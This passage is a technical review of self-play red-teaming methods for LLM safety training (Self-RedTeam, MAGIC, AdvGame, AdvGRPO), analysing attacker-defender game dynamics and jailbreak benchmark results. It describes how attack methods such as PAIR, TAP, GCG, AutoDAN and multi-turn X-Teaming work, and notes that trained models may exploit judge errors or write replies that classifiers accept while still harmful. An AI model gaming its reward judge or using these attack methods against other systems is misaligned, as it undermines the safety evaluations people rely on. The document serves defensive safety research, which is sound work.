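One Self-RedTeam experiment suggests that the penalties may be too weak to keep the attacker's rewrites faithful. Training only the attacker, against a fixed defender, lowered the share of faithful rewrites to about 60%, so the attacker could evidently get more reward from unfaithful ones. The appendix argument also leaves out the KL penalty and the conversation examples, both of which can change where training ends up.

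The refusal reward does rule out one trivial solution, in which the defender refuses everything. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a defender can be part of a Nash equilibrium in the idealised game behind the safety theorem, if the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer scores better than a refusal. Under the rewards used in training, always refusing is not an equilibrium, because the attacker could do better against such a defender by sending innocent requests, and the defender could then gain by answering them.

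### What sharing does to rest points

Two separate networks stop moving only when both players' gradients are zero. A shared network receives the sum of the two updates. If θ stands for the shared parameters, each step is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · ∂V/∂x + η · ∂V/∂y, taken at x = y = θ(t)

A rest point therefore needs only ∂V/∂x = ∂V/∂y. Both gradients can be large as long as they match.

For V = xy, ∂V/∂x = y and ∂V/∂y = x. When x = y = θ, both derivatives equal θ, so the two players' updates cancel. Every value of θ is therefore a rest point, although only θ = 0 is an equilibrium. In the shop, θ = 0 means that the defender guards against role-play 20% of the time and the attacker uses it 50% of the time. Since x = 0.2 − p and y = q − 0.5, setting θ = 0.1 lowers the defender's rate to 10% and raises the attacker's to 60%. The code then leaks 51% of the time, and training never changes either policy.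 A new attacker that always uses role-play gets the code 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 60% = 55% of the time.

A KL-like penalty makes this worse in the toy game. If each role is penalised for moving away from a reference value θ₀, the game's updates still cancel and only the pull towards θ₀ remains. Training then returns to the starting model, however strong or weak the penalty is.

The cancellation is exact only if the roles have equal weight. In Self-RedTeam, the defender replies in every round but the attacker writes a prompt in only half of them, so there are about two defender outputs for every attacker output. If the attacker's gradient has weight τ relative to the defender's, the toy update becomes

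θ(t+1) = (1 − η(1 − τ)) · θ(t)

With τ = ½, θ shrinks to zero and training reaches the equilibrium. This depends on how the attacker and defender share parameters. If the attacker used −θ instead of θ, the same weights would drive θ away from zero.

Role instructions could reduce the problem in a large network by making the two roles rely on different parameters. Suppose there are two parameters, with the defender relying mostly on the first and the attacker mostly on the second:

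x = θ₁ + sθ₂

y = θ₂ + sθ₁

Here s measures the overlap between the roles, from 0 for none to 1 for complete sharing. Working out both players' gradients and adding the updates gives

θ₁(t+1) = θ₁(t) − η(1 − s²)θ₂(t)

θ₂(t+1) = θ₂(t) + η(1 − s²)θ₁(t)

These are the original updates for V = xy with a smaller step size. For any s below 1, the false rest points disappear, leaving only the equilibrium. The pair still spirals around it, but more slowly. With s = 0.9 and η = 0.1, each turn takes about 330 steps instead of 63, so a developer could easily mistake the slow cycle for convergence.

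La Malfa and colleagues write out the corresponding update for a language model. For a prompt and reply with defender reward r, it is the average of

r × (gradient of log-probability of the reply − gradient of log-probability of the prompt)

If the defender handles an attack well, the update makes the reply more likely and the attack less likely. If the attack succeeds, the update does the reverse. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the attacker and defender updates conflict in a shared network, which then settles in a "stagnant middle ground" where attacks put little pressure on the defender. But separate networks would receive the same updates, and in a shared network these interfere only to the extent that writing prompts and answering them depend on the same parameters. Neither team measured the overlap between the attacker and defender gradients, so it remains unknown whether role instructions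 keep the updates separate or whether the updates ever cancel in Self-RedTeam.

There is some evidence that the roles interfere with each other. In a sample of 4,527 attempts from a Llama 3.1 model during training, the attacker refused to write the attack 25% of the time. The defender learns to refuse requests for harmful text, and the attacker's instructions are such a request. Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training can "leak" into the attacker role through the shared parameters, but they attribute the high rate mainly to Llama's existing tendency to refuse too much. In three Qwen models, the attacker refused at most 0.11% of the time.

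The results for an "abliterated" Llama, a version with its refusal behaviour removed, are harder to explain by habits the model had before training. At that point, it responded safely to only 1.4% of the toxic requests in one benchmark. During training, it refused 7.2% of the time when playing the attacker, and at least some of these refusals probably came from what it learned as a defender.

### What self-play added

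Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the ordinary and abliterated versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They tested them on ready-made jailbreaks from WildJailbreak that were not used in training. The attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful reply) fell from 87% to 54% for the 3-billion Qwen model, from 86% to 49% for the 7-billion and from 74% to 37% for the 14-billion. It fell from 68% to 21% for the ordinary Llama and from 99% to 24% for the abliterated one. The abliterated model also became less useful, answering 81% of innocent prompts that looked suspicious, down from 99%.

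La Malfa and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam's Qwen models and measured smaller gains than Self-RedTeam reported. For the largest model, they found a fall from 85% to 66% on the same benchmark. Different checkpoints or test settings might explain the gap.

The team's comparison of training methods on Qwen2.5-14B shows which components mattered. In the table, "examples" means the added conversation data. HarmBench is another set of jailbreaks, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers over a stronger model's on ordinary requests.

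| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | HarmBench attack success | Suspicious-looking innocent prompts answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 30.8% | 3.1% | 94.8% | 37.7% |
| Defender only, with examples | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
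| Self-play, with examples (full method) | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play gave lower attack success than defender-only training, with or without the examples. But the defender-only runs used plain seeds instead of rewritten prompts, so the comparison doesn't show whether the attacker has to keep learning. Self-play also had 50% more training samples. Training a defender on rewrites from a frozen attacker would help separate these explanations.

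The examples restored the model's conversational ability but raised WildJailbreak attack success by ten percentage points. Training on them updates the same parameters as the game, so the full method may not end where the game alone would. Private reasoning made little difference to this model's safety. It mattered more for the ordinary Llama, which answered only 53% of the harmless prompts that look suspicious after self-play without reasoning, compared with 94% after the full method.

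### More varied attacks

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker alone, against a fixed defender, and compared about 250 of its attacks with about 250 from self-play. GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics. Wrapping the request in a detailed story or setting accounted for 86% of the attacks from the attacker trained alone, while the most common tactic in self-play accounted for 30%. The effective number of tactics, which depends on how evenly the attacks were spread across them, was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the attacker trained alone.

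An attacker facing a fixed defender needs only one prompt that works best, so its attacks would narrow as it approached a best response. At an equilibrium like the one in the shop example, the attacker has to mix tactics. The self-play attacks all came from the last ten or so training steps, so a slow rotation between tactics over the run doesn't explain their variety. But variety alone doesn't show that the mix is an equilibrium, since an attacker that has learned very little may also produce varied prompts.

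Much of the variety in the attacks may have existed before training. On a measure of how much the attacks differ in meaning, self-play scored 0.866 and the untrained abliterated Llama scored 0.832. The paper also reports that the self-play attacks were much less predictable under the untrained model, with a perplexity of 24.7 compared with 8.6. But it is inconsistent about which attacks the 8.6 describes. An appendix table assigns it to the untrained model's attacks, while the main text assigns it to those of the attacker trained alone.

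In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025) explained why the team expected variety. The defender would patch each attack as soon as the attacker found it, forcing the attacker to look elsewhere until it had covered the whole space of attacks. An effective count of fewer than five tactics out of 35 falls far short of that coverage.

### Attacks that adapt to the defender

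Three further tests used attackers that can search for a weakness in the trained model. PAIR uses a language model to revise a single prompt after seeing how the target replied. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts by combining and altering those that work best. X-Teaming spreads an attack over several turns of conversation. Here it had ten plans for each of 50 harmful goals and three turns to carry out each plan. The table gives attack success before and after the full method:

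| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

Every figure improved, and PAIR's success rate fell by 39% to 51% in relative terms. The X-Teaming results are much weaker. On the 7B model, its attacks succeeded for 44 of the 50 goals before training and 40 after (88% to 80%), a difference that could easily be chance.

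### How close training came to the Nash endpoint

Liu and colleagues cite their training curves as evidence that training moves towards the safe region predicted by their theory. Averaged over three runs, the self-play defender starts out weak and improves until almost all its replies are harmless, while the attacker's success declines. But the defender-only runs also reach nearly perfect harmlessness, and do so sooner, even though they have no adaptive attacker and produce models that do worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A curve that levels off near 100% may therefore show only that the defender has mastered the prompts it gets. The learning rate had also fallen to about a third of its initial value when training stopped at step 200, which would flatten the curves anyway.

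The trained defenders had not reached the Nash equilibrium in Self-RedTeam's theorem, where the defender gives no unsafe reply to any permitted prompt. The 14B model failed on 37% of the ready-made WildJailbreak prompts, which are single messages, many of them disguised versions of the same kinds of request the attacker had to rewrite. It also failed on 8% of another set of jailbreaks. WildGuard scored the replies in both tests. X-Teaming's successes are not direct evidence against equilibrium, because the theorem covers a single exchange and X-Teaming uses three turns. Some of PAIR's and AutoDAN's successes could be disagreements between classifiers, since the judge in those tests was not WildGuard.

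The KL penalty is unlikely to account for the remaining failures. Suppose a harmful reply earns a reward 1 lower than a safe one, and the starting model gives a harmful reply to some prompt 74% of the time. With β = 0.01, the best penalised defender would do so with probability of about 10⁻⁴³. More plausible causes are that training stopped too early, that the attacker rarely wrote prompts like the ones that still succeed, that the conversation examples moved the model away from this optimum, or that the network couldn't improve on every prompt at once. The published measurements don't distinguish between these causes.

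Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect Nash equilibrium and zero harmfulness may be hard to achieve in practice. Jaques described the game as at least "pointing us in the right direction" towards a provably safe model. The fall in attack success is consistent with this weaker claim.

A better test of exploitability would freeze a Self-RedTeam defender and train a new attacker against it. The closest published experiment is a tournament by La Malfa and colleagues, who trained attackers and defenders with separate sets of weights added to a frozen model. On 100 harmful requests, their attackers succeeded against the Self-RedTeam defenders 17% of the time for the 3B model and 18% for the 7B model. Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded against La Malfa and colleagues' defenders 6% of the time at both sizes.

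The new attackers had not trained against the Self-RedTeam defenders, so an attacker that had might do even better. Self-RedTeam's own attackers were also fairly weak against the untrained models, with success rates of 18% and 9%, compared with 35% and 24% for the attackers with separate weights. An equilibrium attacker only has to do well against the equilibrium defender, so these low rates don't prove failure. But the smaller Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of an attack, which would have given its defender little practice.

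The tournament does not isolate the effect of sharing parameters, because the methods also differ in other ways. La Malfa and colleagues trained only the added weights and set the defender's learning rate at three times the attacker's, while Self-RedTeam updates the whole network. Separate weights also had no consistent advantage in the 14B model. Self-RedTeam resisted WildJailbreak and HarmBench attacks better at that size but did slightly worse on a third set of jailbreaks.

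## MAGIC and AdvGame: two networks, trained in turn or together

MAGIC and AdvGame give the attacker and defender separate networks, so one player's update can't change the other's parameters. In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues train one network for a block of steps while the other stays frozen, then swap. In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues update both networks in every iteration. The two systems also use different rewards and learning rules, so a difference in their results could have several causes.

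### MAGIC's blocks

Language models that have had safety training often refuse to write attacks. Wen and colleagues therefore first train the attacker on examples from SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests rewritten in 20 ways, including slang, role-play and translation. Each example comes with reasoning that explains the rewrite. The game then runs in blocks:

1. The attacker stays frozen for 15 steps while GRPO trains the defender on the attacker's prompts.
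2. The defender stays frozen for 15 steps while GRPO trains the attacker to write prompts that beat it.
3. The blocks repeat until training stops at step 200.

Both networks train with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ in blocks of equal length, so the configured speed ratio τ is 1. If the 200 steps count both players' updates, the defender gets 105 and the attacker 95. The effective ratio is harder to estimate. Late in training, about 9% of the attacker's prompts succeed. GRPO compares only four outputs at a time here, and four independent attempts would all fail 69% of the time. The attacker would learn nothing about causing harm from those groups. The defender's learning slows too, by an amount that depends on how often its four replies to the same prompt differ.

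Wen and colleagues include a KL penalty in their written objective but set its weight to zero in these runs, so the leak rates calculated earlier for a penalised defender don't apply to the published models. The rewards are H = 1 for a safe reply and F = 0.5 for correctly refusing or answering, so H is larger than F, as their safety theorem requires.

### What a frozen defender leaves out

Wen and colleagues describe the alternating blocks on their code page as an approximation to "bilevel best-response dynamics". The attacker chooses at the first level and the defender responds as well as it can at the second, so this is the attacker-led game.

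To solve the leader-follower game with the attacker as leader, the attacker's gradient would need an implicit term that accounts for how the defender responds. Freezing the defender leaves that term out.

Game B, V = x² + 2xy + y²/2, shows the difference. Suppose the defender is frozen at x = 0 and the attacker is at y = 1. The attacker's gradient, 2x + y, equals 1, so the attacker moves further from the origin. But the defender's best reply to y = 1 is x = −1, which lowers V to −½. An attacker that accounted for this reply would return to y = 0, where V is zero.

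The missing term is zero if the defender is already at a best response. At x = −1 and y = 1, for example, the attacker's gradient is −1 and points back towards the origin. A long enough defender block could bring the defender to a best response before the attacker's first step. But by the attacker's fifteenth step, the defender may be far from a best response to the updated attacker. To follow the two-level problem, Wen and colleagues would have to retrain the defender almost to a best response after every attacker step. With equal blocks of 15, MAGIC is a form of alternating gradient play.

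Longer blocks for both players wouldn't fix this. If every block ended at a best response, the players in the shop's table would keep cycling through its four cells. In V = xy, a player's gradient depends only on the opponent, so a block of k steps has the same effect as one step k times as large. With η = 0.1, blocks of 15 steps keep the pair on an ellipse about 2.6 times as long as it is wide, and blocks of 20 or more send it further and further from equilibrium. In Game B at equal speeds, training converges with blocks of up to 13 steps but diverges with longer ones, because the attacker moves too far before the defender responds.

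The defender-led point of Game A, the origin, becomes unstable with even less defender training. While the attacker is frozen, each defender step moves the defender further from the origin. At η = 0.1, a defender block of more than six steps makes the origin unstable, even if the attacker reaches its exact best response in every block.

No one has measured how far MAGIC's networks move in a block compared with the curvature of V. If 15 steps change them only slightly, MAGIC should behave much like ordinary gradient play at a speed ratio near 1. In the small games, that ratio led to the attacker-led point of Game B and away from the defender-led point of Game A. The code has an option to switch players according to the attack success rate instead of the step count, which would vary the ratio during a run.

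### What the learning attacker added to MAGIC

Wen and colleagues compared the full method with simpler training methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The middle columns show results on WildJailbreak prompts, and the last column shows the AlpacaEval score.

| Training | Attack success | Suspicious-looking innocent prompts answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 33.7% |
| Defender only, on plain requests | 2.4% | 49.6% | 34.5% |
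| Defender against a frozen, pretrained attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 23.5% |
| Both players, attacker not pretrained | 8.0% | 87.6% | 28.2% |
| Both players, attacker pretrained (full method) | 19.8% | 96.8% | 33.2% |

The 2.4% comes from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 12.7% for the same run, probably copied by mistake from the frozen-attacker run.

Among the trained defenders, the one from the full method was the easiest to jailbreak. Its advantage was that it refused fewer innocent requests and stayed more useful in conversation. Llama 3.1 showed the same trade-off. Training against a frozen attacker left attack success at 2.8% but innocent prompts answered at 68.0%, while the full method gave 28.1% and 95.6%. (The paper's main comparison reports 14.7% attack success for the full method on Llama, and doesn't explain the difference.)

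MAGIC's rewards put the two kinds of failure on one scale. The defender earns 3 points less for a harmful answer than for a correct refusal, and 1 point less for refusing an innocent request than for answering it. On equal numbers of harmful and innocent WildJailbreak prompts, the full method's defender would average 1.19 out of a possible 1.5, compared with 1.27 for the defender trained against a frozen attacker and 1.32 for the one whose attacker learned without pretraining. The case for the full method therefore depends on qualities that the game doesn't reward, such as ordinary conversation. The test prompts also come from a fixed collection, so the scores could differ against an attacker that adapts.

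### The evidence that MAGIC reached an equilibrium

Wen and colleagues saved attackers and defenders at different stages of training and tested them against each other on 320 HarmBench requests. In these cross-play tests, the attackers improved early on, the defenders adapted quickly, and later attackers had more trouble finding effective prompts. They conclude that the game gradually stabilised and reached an equilibrium.

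The table supports the claim that training stabilised. But a test for equilibrium must show whether a different attacker would do better, and this table can't, because every attacker in it comes from the same run. The attacker could also have stopped improving because most of its GRPO groups contained only failures.

Another experiment comes a little closer to testing for an equilibrium. An attacker rewrote each of 600 harmful requests once, and GPT-4o judged the replies. Against the untrained Qwen model, MAGIC's attacker succeeded 58.0% of the time and an untrained attacker 37.3%. Against MAGIC's defender, the rates were 9.0% and 10.5%. At equilibrium, MAGIC's attacker would do at least as well against this defender as any alternative. The untrained attacker's lead is only nine prompts and could be chance, but an untrained model is a weak alternative. Wen and colleagues attribute the result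 to the defender's training against this particular attacker, so other attackers may find weaknesses that this one missed.

Attackers that search for weaknesses did much better. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of attack strategies, still succeeded on 54.7% of HarmBench requests after training, down from 75.0%. X-Teaming, whose multi-turn conversations fall outside the one-exchange game, succeeded on 85.4% of its goals when it could try ten strategies for each, down from 94.9%.

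The judges' scores also differ for the trained defender. On 320 plain HarmBench requests, the untrained model's failure rate was 25.0% according to the classifier Qwen3Guard and 25.6% according to GPT-4o. After training, the rates were 1.9% and 13.4%. Wen and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4o's finer and stricter scoring. But the defender may have learned to write replies that safety classifiers accept, since a classifier supplies its reward. In that case, the attacker and defender could be close to equilibrium under the classifier's scoring while the defender still produces harmful answers.

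### Why AdvGame doesn't reverse the defender's reward

AdvGame trains its defender to "deflect" harmful requests by steering the user towards safe, related information, rather than just refusing. The defender should still comply with innocent requests. To stop the attacker from winning with gibberish, Paulus and colleagues reward it when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects an innocent one.

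Suppose the judge scores three replies to the shopkeeper prompt from 0 to 10. The figures are invented.

| Reply | Defender's reward (deflection) | Attacker's reward if reversed | Attacker's reward in AdvGame (compliance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers the public sale dates instead | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Leaks the code | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the reversed reward, gibberish is worth as much to the attacker as the code. With AdvGame's reward, only the leak pays.

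Gibberish is less of a problem for MAGIC and Self-RedTeam because their classifiers label harm and refusal separately. If a classifier labels gibberish as harmless but not a refusal, a MAGIC attacker gets −0.5 for causing gibberish and +1.5 for causing a harmful answer, so its rewards still favor harmful answers. Paulus and colleagues don't report a run of AdvGame with reversed rewards, which would show whether its attacker learns to cause gibberish.

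The cost of separate rewards is that the defender's result at a Nash equilibrium may no longer equal its minimax value. Suppose the shop has two versions of its assistant, and an attacker can either try role-play to get the code or send a string of symbols that makes the assistant produce gibberish:

| | Attacker uses role-play | Attacker sends symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | leaks 10% of the time | gibberish 90% of the time |
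| Version 2 | leaks 30% of the time | gibberish 20% of the time |

An attacker that is rewarded only for leaks always uses role-play, so the defender chooses version 1. Neither gains by switching, and the assistant fails 10% of the time. But someone who wants to break version 1 in any way can make it fail 90% of the time, while the worst case for version 2 is 30%. In the zero-sum game, where the attacker is also rewarded for gibberish, the defender would use version 1 one time in nine and hold failures to about 28%. A shop that worried only about leaks would still be right to choose version 1. AdvGame's equilibrium can therefore be a good target, provided that real attackers want what the training attacker is rewarded for.

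### Learning from comparisons

In each iteration of AdvGame, the attacker writes two versions of a seed request. A judge model discards any version that changes the request's meaning. The defender then writes two replies to each remaining version, and the judge picks the better reply. To train the attacker, the judge compares the winning replies to the two versions and picks the one that complies when the defender should deflect, or deflects when it should comply. Both networks then update from their own pairs of winners and losers.

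Paulus and colleagues train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For a winning output w and a losing output l, the loss is

−log σ( β · log [ (π(w) / π_ref(w)) / (π(l) / π_ref(l)) ] )

where σ converts any number into a probability. The loss falls as the model makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, compared with the reference model. It comes from the formula for the best KL-penalised policy in the prompt-and-reply game. Comparing two outputs for the same prompt cancels the hard-to-compute number Z, and the judge's preferences take the place of explicit rewards.

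The weight β = 0.1 still allows large changes. If the judge prefers one reply 73% of the time, the implied difference in reward is 1, and the loss is smallest when training multiplies the odds of that reply over the other by about 22,000. Another version of AdvGame, based on IPO, uses a squared loss that limits the factor to about 150, but the two versions gave similar results.

The updates are simultaneous, since both networks learn from data generated before either one changes. The networks also have the same learning rate, 10⁻⁶, but each seed can produce two pairs of replies and only one pair of attacks. The configured attacker-to-defender speed ratio is therefore about 1 if the code averages over pairs, and could be as low as ½ if it sums over them.

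MAGIC freezes the defender while the attacker trains, so the defender can't respond to new attacks. AdvGame roughly approximates that response: its judge compares attacks by the better of the defender's two replies, which is the one the defender is learning to give. This favours attacks that work reliably, because an attack that causes a leak half the time makes both replies leak only a quarter of the time. Paulus and colleagues found that comparing attacks this way led to a slightly better defender.

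### Averaged copies and the trouble with GRPO

AdvGame doesn't generate its training data with the latest networks. Each player has a second copy whose weights are a running average:

average(t+1) = (1 − γ) · average(t) + γ · current

These averaged copies generate all the attacks and replies, and Paulus and colleagues release them as the final models. They set γ = 0.95 and call it a decay rate. Taken literally, their formula would replace 95% of the average at every step, leaving almost no averaging. But "decay rate" usually means the weight on the old average, which would put the copies about 19 steps behind the networks being trained. Removing the averages has a large effect, which suggests that the copies did lag.

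The idea comes from Nash-MD, a method in which a model trains against a mixture of itself and its reference. Sampling from that mixture takes too much computation for a large model, so Paulus and colleagues use the running average as an approximation. The average soon differs from the mixture, however. With a weight of 0.95 on the old average, the starting model contributes only 0.6% after 100 steps, so the average no longer holds training near the starting model and instead follows the current model with a delay.

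A delay doesn't stop the cycling in V = xy. Suppose both players update at the same time with η = 0.1, each against a copy of its opponent that lags in this way. After 100 steps, the pair is about 20 times as far from equilibrium as when it started, compared with 1.64 times without the copies. The averaged pair is about 11 times as far away. Any benefit from the delay in AdvGame probably comes from something else, such as less noisy training data.

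The benefit was large for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives attack success on three sets of jailbreaks. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a collection of prompts that people have used in practice.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| DPO with averaged copies (main method) | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Main method without averaged copies | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
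| Main method with separate scores instead of comparisons | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Main method with an attacker trained only on format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| GRPO with averaged copies | 33.6% | 55.6% | 63.7% |

With GRPO, using averaged copies made the defender much less safe, and on HarmBench and DAN it ended up worse than the untrained model. GRPO works best on samples from the model it is updating, while the preference losses can use pairs that another model wrote. Averaging therefore isn't a general way to stabilise attacker-defender games. Training a DPO defender against a fixed attacker, with and without averaging, would show whether the benefit depends on the attacker being trained too.

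Paulus and colleagues also found that rewards fluctuated more under GRPO and that the defender's reward on held-out prompts declined. On Llama 3.1, the GRPO defender resisted most attacks but answered only 45.6% of innocent prompts that look suspicious, down from 98.8%. GRPO itself may not be the cause, because the main GRPO run used separate scores and no averaged copies, and DPO without averaged copies did worse on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. MAGIC also trains with GRPO, against an opponent that stays fixed for 15 steps. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), defenders trained with GRPO against a learning attacker match AdvGame on HarmBench and WildGuardTest but do worse on WildJailbreak and DAN. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better settings or rewards might improve their GRPO results.

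### How the two systems compare

Both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B before and after training. XSTest consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Linux process. TAP extends PAIR by exploring several lines of attack at once. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters, often unreadable, that makes the model comply.

| Measure | MAGIC | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|
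| HarmBench attack success | 36.3% → 5.5% | 31.6% → 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak attack success | 70.1% → 19.8% | 69.6% → 8.5% |
| DAN attack success | 32.7% → 4.3% | 36.3% → 10.3% |
| PAIR attack success | 44.4% → 25.3% | 45.0% → 7.2% |
| TAP attack success | 63.8% → 35.6% | 48.8% → 10.0% |
| GCG attack success | 43.9% → 11.3% | 61.6% → 25.3% |
| WildJailbreak innocent prompts answered | 99.2% → 96.8% | 100% → 94.4% |
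| XSTest innocent prompts answered | 94.0% → 94.5% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| AlpacaEval | 33.7% → 33.2% | 29.9% → 27.6% |

The teams used different judges for the ready-made jailbreaks and different settings for the adaptive attacks, so small differences are hard to interpret. But both tested the Self-RedTeam defender. PAIR succeeded against it 31.9% of the time in MAGIC's tests and 37.2% in AdvGame's, and TAP succeeded about 40% of the time in both. AdvGame's much lower figures for PAIR and TAP are therefore probably not just due to easier tests. GCG succeeded against Self-RedTeam 22.5% of the time in MAGIC's tests and 23.4% in AdvGame's. MAGIC did better than this baseline on GCG, and AdvGame did slightly worse. AdvGame focuses on attacks that people can read, and its KL penalty keeps the attacker used in training from producing strings like GCG's.

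Both methods had some drawbacks on larger or different models. MAGIC lowered WildJailbreak attack success on Qwen2.5-14B from 58.3% to 7.6%, but the model's AlpacaEval score fell from 38.1% to 31.0%. On Llama 3.1, AdvGame raised the score on ArenaHard, a test of difficult everyday requests, from 33.6% to 41.0%. But attack success on DAN fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%, and the share of suspicious-looking innocent prompts that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues blame the weaker Llama attacker, which wrote too few innocent prompts that looked suspicious.

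Paulus and colleagues also tested LifelongSA, an earlier system built on a similar Llama model. It alternates between attacker and defender in much longer phases and retrains the defender from scratch each time. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 0.1% of the time, but it answered only 11.2% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious. The systems differ in more than phase length, so the longer phases may not explain these results.

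### AdvGame's distance from its equilibrium

AdvGame's smooth training curves are weak evidence that it reached the Nash equilibrium that Paulus and colleagues describe. When they replaced comparisons with separate scores, the rewards rose but the defender became less safe. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, and they interpret this as a sign that the models were exploiting the judge's mistakes. A reward curve can therefore level off at a high value while the defender still has serious weaknesses.

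The attacker's results are better evidence about whether training came near an equilibrium. With ten attempts per HarmBench request, AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the untrained Qwen model and 11.3% against the trained defender. PAIR and TAP succeeded slightly less often against the same defender. None of the readable attacks tested clearly beat the training attacker, as one would expect near an equilibrium. But PAIR and TAP search for individual prompts, so their results don't show whether a new attacker trained against the frozen defender would do better.

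The KL penalty is too weak to explain the remaining failures. The untrained Qwen model fails on 69.6% of WildJailbreak prompts and the trained one on 8.5%. If these were the failure rates on one typical prompt, the best penalised defender would still fail 8.5% of the time only if the judge preferred the safe reply in just 58% of comparisons. A competent judge should prefer it far more often, so the defender had probably not reached its regularised equilibrium on prompts like these, possibly because the attacker rarely wrote similar ones.

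### The case against a shared network

Both teams chose separate networks partly in response to Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues argue that a shared network mixes opposed objectives, lets one role's gradients affect the other, and can make the attacker refuse to attack. They add that a model able to write harmful attacks when given the right instructions must be unsafe as a defender. Wen and colleagues list avoiding "gradient conflict" as one of MAGIC's advantages.

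Of these problems, refusal has the strongest evidence. Llama 3.1 refused to write attacks in AdvGame, as it had in Self-RedTeam, so Paulus and colleagues used the abliterated version as their attacker. With two networks, a developer can remove the attacker's refusals without changing the defender. The concern about attack-writing is also reasonable, since anyone with access to a Self-RedTeam defender could give it the attacker's instructions. But Self-RedTeam's defender became safer while learning to attack, so the ability to write attacks doesn't by itself stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

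MAGIC and AdvGame both resist most attacks better than Self-RedTeam, but neither paper tested a shared network within its own method. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and AdvGame's GRPO version on Qwen2.5-7B. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the AdvGame model 22.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam, and PAIR attacks succeeded 15.0% of the time, compared with 37.2%. The AdvGame model did worse on plain HarmBench requests, failing on 8.4% compared with 3.8%. It was also trained with a different attacker reward and judge, so separate networks may explain only part of the difference.

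Training budgets differed too. Paulus and colleagues allowed each AdvGame run up to 48 hours on 16 H200 processors, or 768 processor-hours, while a Self-RedTeam run takes at most 16 processor-hours. A fairer test would use the same method, rewards and budget for one shared network and for two separate ones, and compare the gradients of the two roles during training.

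## AdvGRPO and its frozen-defender control: attackers that narrow

Paulus and colleagues got poor results when they trained AdvGame's two networks with GRPO. Microsoft's AI red team had more success with AdvGRPO, which *Learning to Attack and Defend* introduced in June 2026. Its defenders resist most jailbreaks, but its attackers tend to settle on one kind of attack. In later experiments, attackers narrowed in the same way against a defender that never changed, where there was no second learner to reach equilibrium or cycle with. Narrowing therefore doesn't by itself show that an attacker has found its equilibrium strategy or is partway through a cycle.

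### Attacker first, then both players

AdvGRPO uses separate networks for the attacker and defender. Before the two play each other, the attacker trains against a fixed OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, using harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection. When the Microsoft team started both networks from scratch, the defender dominated, because refusing weak attacks is easier than finding strong ones. For a Qwen2.5-14B attacker limited to one message, the first stage raised success on unseen AdvBench requests from 23% to 79%. An abliterated Llama model without this training succeeded 14% of the time, so removing a model's refusals doesn't by itself make it a good attacker.

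The trained attacker then faces a new Qwen2.5-7B defender. The two networks take turns training for 10 steps while the other stays frozen, for 300 steps in all. Both have a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁶, so the nominal speed ratio τ is about 1, as in MAGIC.

GPT-4.1 is also the judge. It rates each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 10 on how well it fits the request (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). These ratings give the attack reward:

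A = a(c + d) / 200

The attacker earns A, plus a half-weight reward for prompts that are coherent, stay faithful to the request and follow an assigned strategy. The defender earns 1 − A on harmful requests and a helpfulness score on harmless ones.

A gibberish reply has a = 0, so the attacker gets no reward for it. This avoids the problem that led Paulus and colleagues to separate the players' rewards. But the defender gets the full reward of 1 for gibberish, and only 0.5 for a detailed, on-topic reply with no harmful content (a = 10, c = 0, d = 10). To block one way of exploiting this, the team gives the defender zero reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin.

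AdvGRPO standardises each kind of reward separately within a group of outputs, then adds the results and standardises the totals across the batch. Without the first step, a reward that varies little would have almost no influence on training. When every attack in a group fails, GRPO would stall if success were the only reward, but the prompt reward still gives the attacker a gradient. That gradient teaches the attacker to write better-formed prompts, but not which prompts cause harm. The team suggests that the separate scaling and the alternating blocks made GRPO stable here.

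### Safer defenders that refuse more

The previous section's comparison with AdvGame used figures from an earlier version of the AdvGRPO paper, and the revised version reports better defenders. The first three columns of the table show attack success, and the last two show the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the defender answered.

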